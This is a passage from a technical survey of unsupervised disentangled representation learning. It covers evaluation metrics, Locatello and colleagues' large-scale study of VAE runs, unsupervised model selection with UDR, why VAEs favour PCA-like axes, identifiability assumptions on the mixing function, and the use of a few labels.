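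| Claim | Scores to report | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No coordinate mixes factors | DCI disentanglement and informativeness | Mixing, if there are many extra coordinates |
| Each factor has one coordinate | DCI completeness and informativeness, or MIG | Coordinates that hold several factors |
| The code recovers the factors up to reordering and coordinate-wise change | MCC with Spearman correlation, and R² | Mixing, if the factors are correlated |
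| The code recovers the factors up to a linear map | R² | Any linear mixing, which this claim allows |

For general use, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest. It reports the properties separately, handles nonlinear relations and discounts unused coordinates, but it is slow and needs careful tuning. Locatello and colleagues also favour the DCI formulas, ideally computed from both a tree-based importance matrix and a mutual information matrix. If the two matrices rank the models differently, the ranking depends on the estimator and should not be relied on heavily.

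Anyone reporting a disentanglement score should also state the predictor or number of bins used, the number of coordinates, and the number of samples. Locatello and colleagues found that scores were fairly stable between repetitions with 10,000 labelled examples, but much less stable with 100. Prediction accuracy should be reported separately for each factor, because an average can hide a factor that is missing from the representation.

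Two controls make an MCC score interpretable. The first, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, is a random code with the same numbers of coordinates and samples. The second is a deliberate linear mixture of the true factors that keeps their correlations as they are in the data. If the mixture's MCC is 0.95, a trained model's score of 0.96 is not evidence that it separated the factors.

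## Choosing among trained models: the study of 12,000 runs

Learning a disentangled code from unlabelled images requires choosing a method, a penalty strength, and one of the resulting training runs. Disentanglement metrics can guide these choices only if someone already knows the factors. In the empirical half of their 2019 paper, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how much each choice matters and whether it can be made well without labels.

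### Design

The study covered six methods, β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. Each method ran at six strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination, which makes 6 × 6 × 7 × 50 = 12,600 models. The strength is usually the weight of the method's penalty, which ranged from 1 to 16 for the β-VAE. For AnnealedVAE, it is the final value of the target C.

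Four of the data sets, dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D (the three-dimensional scenes that Kim and Mnih used), contain no random noise. The other three are versions of dSprites with a random colour, a noisy background, or a background cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Every model had the same convolutional network, ten code coordinates and 300,000 training steps, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the whole set-up in advance. They trained the models on images alone, then used the true factors to score each model on six metrics.

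### Method, strength and seed

For each data set and metric, Locatello and colleagues tried to predict a model's score from its method alone. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Adding the regularization strength raised the figure to 59 per cent, and they attributed the remaining 41 per cent to the random seed. A small part of that remainder may be noise in the metrics.

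The averages hide large differences between data sets. Averaging their results over the six metrics gives the following percentages:

| Data set | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65 | 83 | 17 |
| Scream-dSprites | 63 | 77 | 23 |
| Color-dSprites | 33 | 64 | 36 |
| dSprites | 34 | 60 | 40 |
| Shapes3D | 20 | 56 | 44 |
| Cars3D | 25 | 40 | 60 |
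| Noisy-dSprites | 19 | 32 | 68 |

The most extreme case is the BetaVAE score on Cars3D, where method and strength together explained 4 per cent of the variance. Sorting 1,800 random scores into 36 groups would explain about 2 per cent, so the settings were almost useless for predicting this score.

No method was consistently the best, and no method had a regularization strength that worked well everywhere. On Cars3D, a good run at a poor strength often beat a bad run at a good strength. Comparing two methods on one or two runs each could therefore easily favour the wrong one.

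### Selecting without labels

One option is to tune on a data set that has labels and reuse the setting on one that doesn't. Locatello and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times. In each trial they picked a seed, a metric and a data set at random, and found which of the 36 combinations of method and strength scored highest. They took a model with that combination but a new random seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the selected combination did at least as well, both in the original study and in the longer 2020 version, which includes an eighth data set.

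| What changed between selection and test | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Seed and metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Seed and data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Seed, metric and data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Random selection would succeed about half the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. If the seed had no effect, the first row would be 100 per cent, since the best combination for one seed would be the best for all of them. The third row is closest to what a practitioner would do, and it is not much better than guessing. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version. Even with a good setting, a practitioner has 50 runs and no way to tell which are good.

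Another option is to select individual runs using quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective or the estimated total correlation. Some of these correlated with the disentanglement metrics on some data sets, but not consistently enough to rely on. The impossibility theorem gives a reason to expect this, because an entangled code can fit the images as well as a disentangled one.

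### Why tuning on a metric is supervision

Researchers often avoided the problem by choosing the setting with the best disentanglement score, which is computed from labels. The training loss uses no labels, but they still influence which model the researcher keeps. The score can also require many labels. Computing the BetaVAE score for one model takes 15,000 cases of 64 image pairs, or about 1.9 million images with chosen factor values, more than twice as many as dSprites contains.

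Locatello and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should compare their results with those of methods that train on the labels. They also object to fixing the settings in advance and then reporting that one of the runs scored well. If each run had a one in twenty chance of separating the factors, at least one of 50 runs would do so 92 per cent of the time, but a user without labels would not know which.

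### How far the results reach

The data sets are toy images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values are all equally common. Real data are harder in all these ways, so there is probably no reliable recipe for them either, although the percentages may differ. The 2020 version added photographs of a real robotic arm, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models, and reported the same averages of 37 and 59 per cent.

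The percentages also depend on the strengths tested. With a narrower range, the seed would have accounted for more of the variance, and a method whose best strength lay outside its six values would look worse than it is. Locatello and colleagues kept the architecture, code size and optimiser fixed, so a different network might give consistent results across seeds. They also used batches of 64 images, compared with 2,048 in the original β-TCVAE experiments, although Chen and colleagues had found that small batches made little difference.

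### Sampled codes and mean codes

Most of the six methods are designed to make the coordinates of the sampled code independent, but the representation is usually the vector of means. To see whether this matters, Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted one Gaussian to the samples and another to the means, and computed the total correlation of each.

As the penalty increased, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The rise was substantial for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and smaller for FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

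In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) explain how the total correlation of the means can differ from that of the sampled coordinates. In their example, the first coordinate's mean has variance 1, and the second coordinate's mean is always a tenth of the first. The means are perfectly correlated, so their total correlation is infinite. The encoder then adds noise of variance 0.01 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second. Both sampled coordinates have variance 1.01, and their covariance is 0.1. The noise therefore hides almost all of the dependence, leaving a correlation of about 0.1 and a total correlation of only 0.005 nats.

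The second coordinate in this example has nearly collapsed, because its noise is far larger than its signal. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian means, the total correlation of the means can grow without limit while that of the samples stays below a fixed bound. To counter this, they add a penalty on the encoder's noise, which keeps samples close to means. However, a collapsed coordinate needs noise of variance 1 to match the prior, so the penalty also discourages leaving surplus coordinates unused.

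The correlated means may be less of a problem than they seem. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) cites earlier work in which collapsed coordinates were highly correlated with others in the mean code but not in the sampled code. Total correlation does not depend on scale, so a collapsed coordinate whose mean barely varies can raise it as much as one the decoder uses. Removing collapsed coordinates before measuring dependence would avoid this.

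It is also a sensible precaution before using the code. Across 180 models, Clapham and colleagues could still read information about the factors from collapsed coordinates after correcting for scale. A classifier that standardises its inputs could therefore pick up information from coordinates the user believes to be empty.

### Choosing runs that agree

The main reply to the 2019 study uses the variation between seeds to select models. Duan, Matthey and colleagues proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019). UDR gives a run a high score if its coordinates match those of other runs. The method assumes that disentangled runs resemble one another and that entangled runs each differ from the rest.

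The first half of this assumption rests on work by Michal Rolínek and others, who showed that a VAE tends to behave locally like principal component analysis (PCA) because the encoder's Gaussians have uncorrelated coordinates. PCA describes data along perpendicular directions ordered by variance. Different factors usually change the image by different amounts, so this behaviour favours one rotation of the code over the others. The second half is mostly an empirical observation that networks trained on the same task tend to develop different internal representations.

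UDR has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings, and several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure the similarity between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other, and combine these similarities into a score.
4. Give each model the median of its pairwise scores.

The similarity is either an absolute rank correlation or the size of a weight in a lasso regression that predicts one model's coordinates from the other's. The score ignores coordinates whose KL divergence from the prior is 0.01 or less. For each remaining coordinate, let r be its highest similarity to any coordinate of the other model, and let S be the sum of all its similarities. The coordinate contributes r²/S, and the pair's score is the average contribution of the remaining coordinates in both models.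 A coordinate therefore scores well only if it has one strong match and no partial ones.

Suppose two runs both use one coordinate for horizontal position and another for vertical position. Each coordinate has similarities of 1 and 0 with the other run's coordinates, so the score is 1, whatever the order or sign of the coordinates. If the second run instead uses its coordinates for the sum and difference of the positions, every similarity is about 0.71. Each coordinate then contributes 0.5/1.41, so the score is 0.35.

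Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, reusing trained models from the 2019 study. On dSprites and Shapes3D, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four supervised metrics, which rose to 0.60 when they also compared runs across settings. The supervised metrics' average correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67. UDR's correlation with MIG alone varied widely, from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the method and data set.

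UDR needs several runs per setting, but not necessarily 50. For β-VAEs on dSprites, UDR's correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 using five comparisons per model and 0.61 using 45.

UDR is better at finding good settings than at finding a rare good run. If only one run in 50 separates the factors, it has no similar run to match and gets a low score. Duan and colleagues call this the "herd effect" and recommend comparing runs across settings when the aim is to choose a single model. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues described UDR as a heuristic worth exploring but still called unsupervised selection an open challenge. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also called it an open challenge and proposes comparing how pairs of models change during training.

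### When runs agree on a wrong answer

UDR measures how similar the models' representations are, so it bears only on statistical identifiability. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020), which builds on UDR, therefore treats high similarity only as a sign that the models are likely to be disentangled.

Because VAEs resemble PCA, every run could make the same error. Suppose an object can be anywhere in the picture but is usually near one diagonal, so that its horizontal and vertical positions are correlated. PCA on the positions would choose one direction along the diagonal and another across it. If every VAE run did the same, each would record the sum and difference of the positions, and all would get a perfect UDR score.

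Duan and colleagues limit their claim to "non-adversarial" data, and their comparison with supervised metrics used only data sets with independent, evenly distributed factors. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how often runs agree on a wrong answer when factors are correlated.

They also count some disagreements with the official factors as legitimate. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and UDR accepts whichever version the runs agree on. This is reasonable if any tidy description will do, but not if the user needs particular factors.

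Runs can also agree because they all omit the same factor. Duan and colleagues report that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than models that learn all of them, because current methods tend to omit some factors to separate the others more cleanly. They suggest comparing models with the same number of informative coordinates. Checking which details the reconstructions lose would also help detect factors missing from every run.

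### Aligning coordinates across runs

Lang and colleagues' 2026 framework combines several runs instead of selecting one. They train each model ten times, or five times on celebrity photographs. For each run, they build a table of how strongly each coordinate is associated with each input feature, for example by moving one coordinate at a time and recording how much each feature of the reconstruction varies. They cannot simply average these tables, because the order of the coordinates differs between runs.

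Their alignment procedure first separates informative coordinates from collapsed ones by KL divergence and takes the run with the most informative coordinates as the reference. It then matches every other run to the reference, pairing the coordinates with the most correlated feature profiles first and stopping when no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold. Hungarian matching, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, would not be enough by itself because it would also force matches between collapsed coordinates.

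The procedure assigns leftover coordinates at random before averaging, so if a coordinate appears in only a few runs, its average profile will include the profiles of unrelated coordinates. Reporting how many runs contained a match for each coordinate would show which averages to trust. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the runs share.

Lang and colleagues summarise the aligned table with a separation index between 0 and 1 that needs no labels. The index is highest when each informative coordinate affects its own set of input features. On simulated tables with known factors, it followed the same trends across models as supervised metrics. It is less suitable for images like those in dSprites. Position and size change many of the same pixels in these images, so even a code that recovered the true factors would score well below 1.

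## Assumptions about how factors produce data that restore uniqueness

VAEs trained on dSprites often give horizontal position its own coordinate, even though coordinates that mix horizontal and vertical position would fit the images equally well. The standard Gaussian prior doesn't explain this, because rotating the code changes neither the prior nor, with a matching decoder, the images. The preference for particular axes comes from a restriction on the encoder that researchers had adopted for convenience. This explanation also suggests assumptions about the mixing function that can make the factors identifiable from unlabelled data.

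### Why a VAE has preferred axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the preference to the encoder's uncorrelated Gaussians. If the encoder could output any Gaussian, rotating its output and the decoder's input together would leave the VAE objective unchanged. But if the encoder describes an image by a Gaussian that is narrow in one coordinate and wide in the other, a 45-degree rotation makes the two coordinates correlated, and the usual encoder cannot output the rotated Gaussian.

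The restriction affects the decoder through the noise in the code:

1. Early in training, each coordinate becomes either active, with noise far smaller than 1, or unused, with noise near 1 and no effect on the decoder. For an active coordinate the KL term is then about ½(μ² − log σ² − 1).
2. Let Jⱼ be column j of the decoder's Jacobian, which is the direction in which the image moves when coordinate j changes. Noise in the code adds about Σⱼ σⱼ²‖Jⱼ‖² to the squared reconstruction error. No term combines two coordinates, because their noise is uncorrelated.
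3. A given KL penalty fixes the product of the σⱼ. The added error is smallest when coordinates with longer columns get less noise, so that σⱼ‖Jⱼ‖ is the same for all of them. What remains depends only on the product of the column lengths.
4. Rotating the code changes the column lengths but not the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only if the columns are perpendicular. The best rotation therefore makes them perpendicular.

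Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns the code (x, y) into three pixel values, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The columns of the decoder's matrix have squared lengths of 50 and 3. If σₓσᵧ = p, the smallest added error is 2√(50 × 3) p, or 24.5p. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest error to 52.4p. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so rotating the original code by about 5 degrees would lower the error slightly, from 24.5p to 23.2p.

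A VAE behaves locally like PCA because its loss favors perpendicular columns. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, for a slightly modified loss, every optimum has perpendicular columns at every training image.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extended the argument to other kinds of pixel, including black-and-white ones. They derived an approximate formula for the best encoder covariance. For Gaussian pixels with variance 1 it is

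Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹.

The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared lengths of J's columns, and the other entries are the dot products between columns. Σ is therefore diagonal exactly when the columns are perpendicular. Other restrictions on Σ also carry over to JᵀJ. When Kumar and Poole let the encoder correlate coordinates only within blocks of two or three, JᵀJ often developed matching blocks.

The formula also shows how the VAE objective can favor one of several models that are indistinguishable under the impossibility theorem. Take a linear decoder with perpendicular columns of lengths 2 and 1, and let β = 1. The true posterior has variances of 0.2 and 0.5 and no correlation, so the encoder can match it. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees makes both variances 0.35 and produces a correlation of size 0.43, which the encoder can't match. Both models give the images the same probability,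 but even with the best uncorrelated Gaussian, the VAE objective is about 0.10 nats per image lower for the rotated one.

If both columns had the same length, the rotation would not worsen the objective, because JᵀJ would be a multiple of the identity. The preference therefore depends on the factors having effects of different strengths. Kumar and Poole tested this on two-dimensional data whose columns had lengths 2 and 1. With an uncorrelated encoder, the runs that came closest to the best objective value all reached the same orientation, apart from swapped or reversed axes.

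They saw no conflict between the argument and the large differences between seeds that Locatello and colleagues had found. Runs can stop short of the optimum, in which case the argument does not apply, and some metrics respond to harmless changes in the learned code.

### Testing the explanation

If uncorrelated Gaussians are responsible, disentanglement should decline when the encoder is free to use correlated ones. Rolínek and colleagues gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix. Simon and colleagues instead gave it a normalizing flow, which can represent non-Gaussian posteriors as well. Scores fell in both experiments:

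| Data and experiment | Score | Uncorrelated encoder | Flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, Rolínek and colleagues | Variant of MIG | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| dSprites, Simon and colleagues | MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Shapes3D, Simon and colleagues | MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

The full covariance matrix is the cleaner test because a flow changes more than the correlations. Rolínek and colleagues also measured how far each decoder was from having perpendicular columns. On dSprites, the distance was 0.76 for the β-VAE, 1.73 for the version with the full covariance matrix and 1.86 for decoders with random weights. The preference is therefore real, but it is far from reliable because results vary widely between runs even with the uncorrelated encoder.

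The results also weaken the older view that VAEs disentangle because the prior favours independent coordinates. Simon and colleagues point out that training also pushes an ordinary normalizing flow towards independent coordinates, since its loss contains the same total correlation term, but the flow does not usually disentangle.

Allen replaced the approximate formula with an exact identity, which helps explain the unreliability. For Gaussian pixels with variance s², the best covariance satisfies

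Σ⁻¹ = I + E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]/(βs²).

Here d(z) is the decoder's output, H contains its second derivatives, and E averages over the codes that the encoder draws for image x. An uncorrelated encoder therefore needs only the average to be diagonal. The columns can be far from perpendicular at particular codes if the deviations cancel out or the term with H offsets them.

A larger β spreads each image's codes over a wider region, so the averages for different images overlap and constrain the decoder in more places. In Allen's dSprites experiments, disentanglement broadly increased with β for uncorrelated encoders but showed no clear trend for encoders with full covariance matrices. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

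All of this concerns the directions a VAE prefers, which need not be the true factors. As Allen notes, Zietlow and others showed in 2021 that perturbing the data, even slightly, can remove disentanglement. A calculation with a linear decoder shows how. Suppose two factors have perpendicular columns with squared lengths 1 and 1.1. Suppose also that every image gains a faint pattern, in pixels the factors do not otherwise affect, with a brightness proportional to the sum of the two factors. If the pattern adds only 0.05 to each squared length, the perpendicular directions turn by 22.5 degrees. The factors are still present and independent, but a VAE would now mix them. If the squared lengths were 1 and 10, the same pattern would turn the directions by only about 0.3 degrees.

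### Restricting the mixing function

The VAE's bias can lead to identifiability if the true mixing function has the property that the VAE favors. Gresele and colleagues proposed such an assumption in 2021, called independent mechanism analysis. It requires the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be perpendicular at every point, so that JᵀJ is diagonal. The assumption draws on a common principle in causal inference that a system's mechanisms work autonomously, which suggests that each factor should change the observation in its own way.

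In the worked example for the impossibility theorem, a rotation between Gaussian conversions scrambled the true factors (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82). If the true factors move the image in perpendicular directions, each at a constant rate of 1, then the rival program's columns at the scrambled point are about (0.47, −1.07) and (0.47, 1.07), measured along those directions. These columns meet at an angle of about 133 degrees, so the rival violates the assumption.

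Requiring perpendicular columns also rules out the Darmois construction, unless the observed variables are already independent. Each component of the construction depends only on the corresponding observed variable and earlier ones, so its Jacobian is triangular. An invertible triangular matrix has perpendicular columns only if it is diagonal, which here means that each observed variable depends only on its corresponding component.

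Ruling out these alternatives still leaves others, but researchers have obtained stronger results from stricter assumptions. The table shows the result under each assumption when the factors are independent.

| Assumption about the mixing function | Condition on the Jacobian J | What unlabelled data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mechanism analysis | JᵀJ is diagonal | Some false solutions are excluded, but full identifiability is not known to follow |
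| Conformal map | JᵀJ = λ(z)I, so all columns are perpendicular and equally long at each point | The factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Local isometry | JᵀJ = I, so small distances do not change | The factors up to a rigid motion, and then up to order, sign and shift if at most one is Gaussian |
| Sparse dependence | Many entries of J are zero, in a suitable pattern | The factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change |

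The first three assumptions are nested, since every local isometry is conformal and every conformal map has perpendicular columns. If two local isometries produce the same data, converting one code into the other preserves distances, so it can only rotate, reflect or shift the code. Linear ICA can then find the remaining rotation. Nelson and colleagues credit Horan and others with first proposing this combination, in 2021. A conformal map may also enlarge or shrink distances by an amount that varies from place to place. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved identifiability for conformal maps.

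Sparse dependence relies on zeros in the Jacobian instead of angles. Suppose one sensor records a, another records b and a third records a + b. Two of the Jacobian's six entries are then zero. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves only one zero, because the third sensor now depends on one coordinate and the other two sensors each depend on both. A preference for more zeros would therefore select the original factors over the rotated ones. In 2022 Zheng, Ng and Zhang used assumptions about patterns of zeros to prove identifiability for nonlinear mixing.

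This assumption suits measurements in which each factor affects only a few variables, and scenes in which separate objects occupy separate pixels. It does not suit the factors of a single object, since a typical dSprites pixel depends on all five factors. Allen objects similarly to related decoders that require groups of coordinates not to interact within a pixel, because changes of rotation, scale or colour would violate that requirement.

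### Orthogonal influence without independence

All the results in the table assume independent factors. Simon and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that perpendicular columns and three other conditions are together enough to restore uniqueness.

- **Smoothness.** The mixing function is invertible, has no noise, and is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series.
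- **Full combinations.** As in their definition of factors, every combination of values is possible. The ranges must also be bounded, so that after stretching each factor separately, the possible values fill a cube.
- **No purely joint variation.** Take two models that produce the same data. At each data point each model has its own set of perpendicular directions, and some rotation R converts one set into the other. If, at some point, all derivatives of R with respect to single coordinates are zero, then all its mixed derivatives must be zero too.

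The last condition is the hardest to interpret. For example, with two coordinates, it excludes a rotation by the angle u₁u₂. Starting from the origin, changing only one coordinate keeps this angle at zero, but changing both makes it nonzero.

To show that any two such models have the same factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change, the proof follows the map h that converts one model's code into the other's:

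1. Because both models have perpendicular columns, the Jacobian of h is a diagonal matrix times R times another diagonal matrix.
2. After the stretching, h maps a cube onto a cube. It must send faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. On a face, this forces one column of R to point along an axis. An edge belongs to so many faces that every column must do so. R therefore only reorders the axes or reverses their signs, and it does so in the same way all along the edge.
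4. The edges that meet at a corner run in every coordinate direction, so all the single-coordinate derivatives of R are zero there. The condition on joint variation then makes every derivative zero.
5. A real-analytic function with no nonzero derivatives at a point is constant. R is therefore the same simple reordering everywhere, and h can do no more than reorder the factors and rescale or bend each one.

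Perpendicular columns alone would not be enough. If the observation were a list of the code's coordinates, the columns would be perpendicular for any data, and the model could fit any distribution without finding structure. The bounds are also necessary when the factors are dependent, because an unbounded space can be squeezed into a cube along many sets of axes.

A companion theorem covers independent factors, which may be unbounded. It keeps the condition on joint variation, allows at most one Gaussian factor, and requires the mixing function to behave regularly even at the extremes of each factor's range.

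The 2019 theorem did not rule out disentanglement under this kind of restriction, although Simon and colleagues present their new theorems as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. In a survey of generalisations of ICA, Forré cautions that independent mechanism analysis is not known to give full identifiability on its own. Allen cites a proof that orthogonal coordinate transformations, which have perpendicular columns, are not identifiable. These statements are compatible with the new theorems only because Simon and colleagues assume more than perpendicular columns.

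The proof therefore depends heavily on the condition about joint variation. Without it, the proof fixes R only along the edges of the cube and establishes little about the interior, where most of the data lie. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a violation would be an effect belonging to several factors together but to none individually, "a mechanism with no owner". This is a reasonable view of separate factors, but the condition compares pairs of models, and it isn't obvious how to measure it on a trained decoder.

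Their experiments tested whether training can find the factors when the assumptions hold. They drew 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independently or from a distribution with strong dependence, and mixed them with functions whose Jacobians had perpendicular columns, some conformal and some not. They typically drew a quarter of the dependent samples uniformly from the cube to guarantee that all combinations could occur. They then trained normalizing flows with and without Gresele and colleagues' penalty for non-perpendicular columns, with 30 runs per configuration and 720 in total.

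The flows without the penalty fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was much better and often close to perfect. It was about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones, but declined with nine factors. In some runs the learned code had folded over on itself, so it satisfied the penalty locally but had the wrong overall shape. An extra loss that kept points near the boundary in place helped, but it required some knowledge of the data's domain.

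The experiments support the theorem in settings designed to meet its assumptions, but they do not show that the method would work on images. Computing the full Jacobian at every training step requires too much computation for high-dimensional data, and Simon and colleagues leave a scalable version as an open problem.

They also found that, for conformal maps, knowing the shape of the region of possible factor values can replace the requirement that it be a cube. With three or more factors, such maps can only shift, rotate, reflect, scale or invert space, where inversion turns a sphere inside out. Inversion changes most bounded shapes, so knowing the shape usually leaves only its symmetries undetermined. A disk is an exception, with many valid solutions, and a crescent in one of their experiments had exactly two.

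### A plain autoencoder followed by linear ICA

Nelson and colleagues require local isometry to hold only approximately. A function is bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if it never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than that factor. With L = 0, it is a local isometry. They prove three results.

Suppose training always gives the same final outputs, as when an autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. If the decoder is bi-Lipschitz in this sense, then the codes from two runs agree up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound shrinks slowly as the decoder gets closer to an isometry. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the square root only from 0.46 to 0.14.

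Applying linear ICA to the code then removes the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the error before ICA. The results so far concern agreement between runs (statistical identifiability) and need few assumptions about how the data arose.

Recovering the true factors (structural identifiability) requires the true mixing function to be nearly isometric as well. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. Under these conditions, every good run approximately recovers the true factors, up to order and sign.

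The map from factors to simple images can be close to an isometry. Moving a white square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal shifts in position change the image equally. If the square's size also varies, the map is no longer an isometry, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. The map is still conformal, and Nelson and colleagues argue that the distortion stays bounded when the factors have limited ranges.

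They trained ordinary autoencoders, varying only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights, which tends to limit how much the decoder stretches distances), and applied ICA to the codes. The table gives InfoMEC scores averaged over four data sets. InfoMEC is a set of metrics that measures the same three properties as the Eastwood and Williams framework.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
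|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

ICA only applies a linear map to the code, so the rise in modularity from 0.39 to 0.65 suggests that the autoencoder had already separated much of the variation, but not along the right axes. The comparison with the other methods is less reliable. Nelson and colleagues took the VAE scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining the models. Like that paper, they used labels to select settings, so all the results are best cases.

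ICA improved modularity less on real photographs than the averages suggest. Three of the data sets are computer renderings, and the fourth, MPI3D, consists of photographs of a real robotic set-up. On MPI3D, ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, below β-TCVAE's 0.51. MPI3D is the most relevant of the four for judging whether real images violate the assumptions, but one data set cannot show whether they do in general.

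Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large existing autoencoder trained on microscope images of stained cells. The images come from experiments in which biologists disrupt a gene and look for changes in the cells. The images also vary between laboratories, microscopes and plates of cells for reasons unrelated to the gene. If a code separates these batch effects from the biology, a classifier trained to recognise disrupted cells on some plates should work better on others.

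The researchers trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the plates and tested them on the rest. They compared the original code with a whitened one, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and rotated the whitened code either at random or by ICA. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a classifier ranks a disrupted sample above an undisturbed one, averaged over the six genes they reported. Concentration measures how much better the most useful quarter of the coordinates predicts the disruption than the rest do.

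| Code | AUROC | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Whitened, random rotation | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Whitened, rotated by ICA | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The random rotation is a useful control because it contains the same information as the ICA rotation, so the difference between them must come from the choice of axes. That choice matters to a classifier built from decision trees because each split uses one coordinate. ICA gave the highest AUROC for all six genes, but whitening alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement over the original code. The experiment shows that the biological signal became more concentrated, but it can't show whether each coordinate captured a separate cause because the true factors are unknown.

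### Can data confirm the assumptions?

The researchers expect little from direct tests of these assumptions. Nelson and colleagues call the bi-Lipschitz condition difficult to test empirically, and Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular columns as a definition of meaningful factors rather than a property to verify in a data set. They also describe full combinations as a property of the underlying process, which a finite sample may not display. Defining meaningful factors by perpendicular columns still leaves open whether those are the factors a user wants.

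Checking whether a trained decoder's Jacobian has perpendicular columns helps only a little, because a model trained to have them will tend to have them whether or not the true mixing function does. Comparing how well restricted and flexible models fit the data is more informative. If the flexible model fits much better, the restriction is probably false, although poor optimisation could produce the same result.

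Some assumptions are easier to refute than others. Under local isometry, shortest paths along the surface formed by the data must obey the geometry of flat space, and a researcher with enough data could find that they don't. With only two factors, the assumption of perpendicular columns can't be refuted locally, because every smooth surface has perpendicular coordinates around any point. A surface usually has many sets of such coordinates, which is another reason further conditions are needed.

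Whether two factors have perpendicular effects can also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose one factor changes two sensor readings by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1). These changes are perpendicular. If the second sensor reports in units half as large, the changes become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are no longer perpendicular. Pixels share a natural scale, but the columns of a medical or financial table generally do not, so an analyst who assumes perpendicular effects in such a table must first justify the scaling.

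The factors of simulated data are known, so we can check directly whether their effects on an image are perpendicular, and for some dSprites images they are not. One example is a long, thin ellipse that slopes upwards from left to right at 45 degrees. Moving it right turns pixels white along its lower edge and black along its upper edge, and moving it up does nearly the reverse, so the two effects are almost opposite. For this image, the movements with perpendicular effects are along the ellipse and across it. An ellipse that slopes the other way has the opposite error, so the errors largely cancel over all 40 orientations. That may be why VAEs can still learn horizontal and vertical position on dSprites. If most of the ellipses sloped the same way, the errors would not cancel, and a VAE might well learn the diagonals instead.

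## Adding labels, pairs, time or actions

A researcher who doubts that the true factors have perpendicular effects can collect more information instead. Even one labelled image is enough to tell apart the two programs in the impossibility theorem. Both can produce the picture of an object with position 0.9 and size 0.5, but the second generates it from the code (0.82, 0.82), which anyone who knows the true values can reject. Pairs of images, time stamps and records of actions give similar but less direct evidence, and each works only if the data meet certain conditions.

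### A few labels

Labels are often the easiest option to obtain, as Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues argued in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019). Annotators can label a hundred images quickly, whereas learning from video takes more computation and a robot arm learns slowly by acting. But annotators must be able to recognise the factors, which rules out many scientific images.

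The study trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. Locatello and colleagues compared two uses of the labels:

- **Selection.** Train 36 models without labels (six strengths and six seeds), and keep the one with the best disentanglement score on the labelled images.
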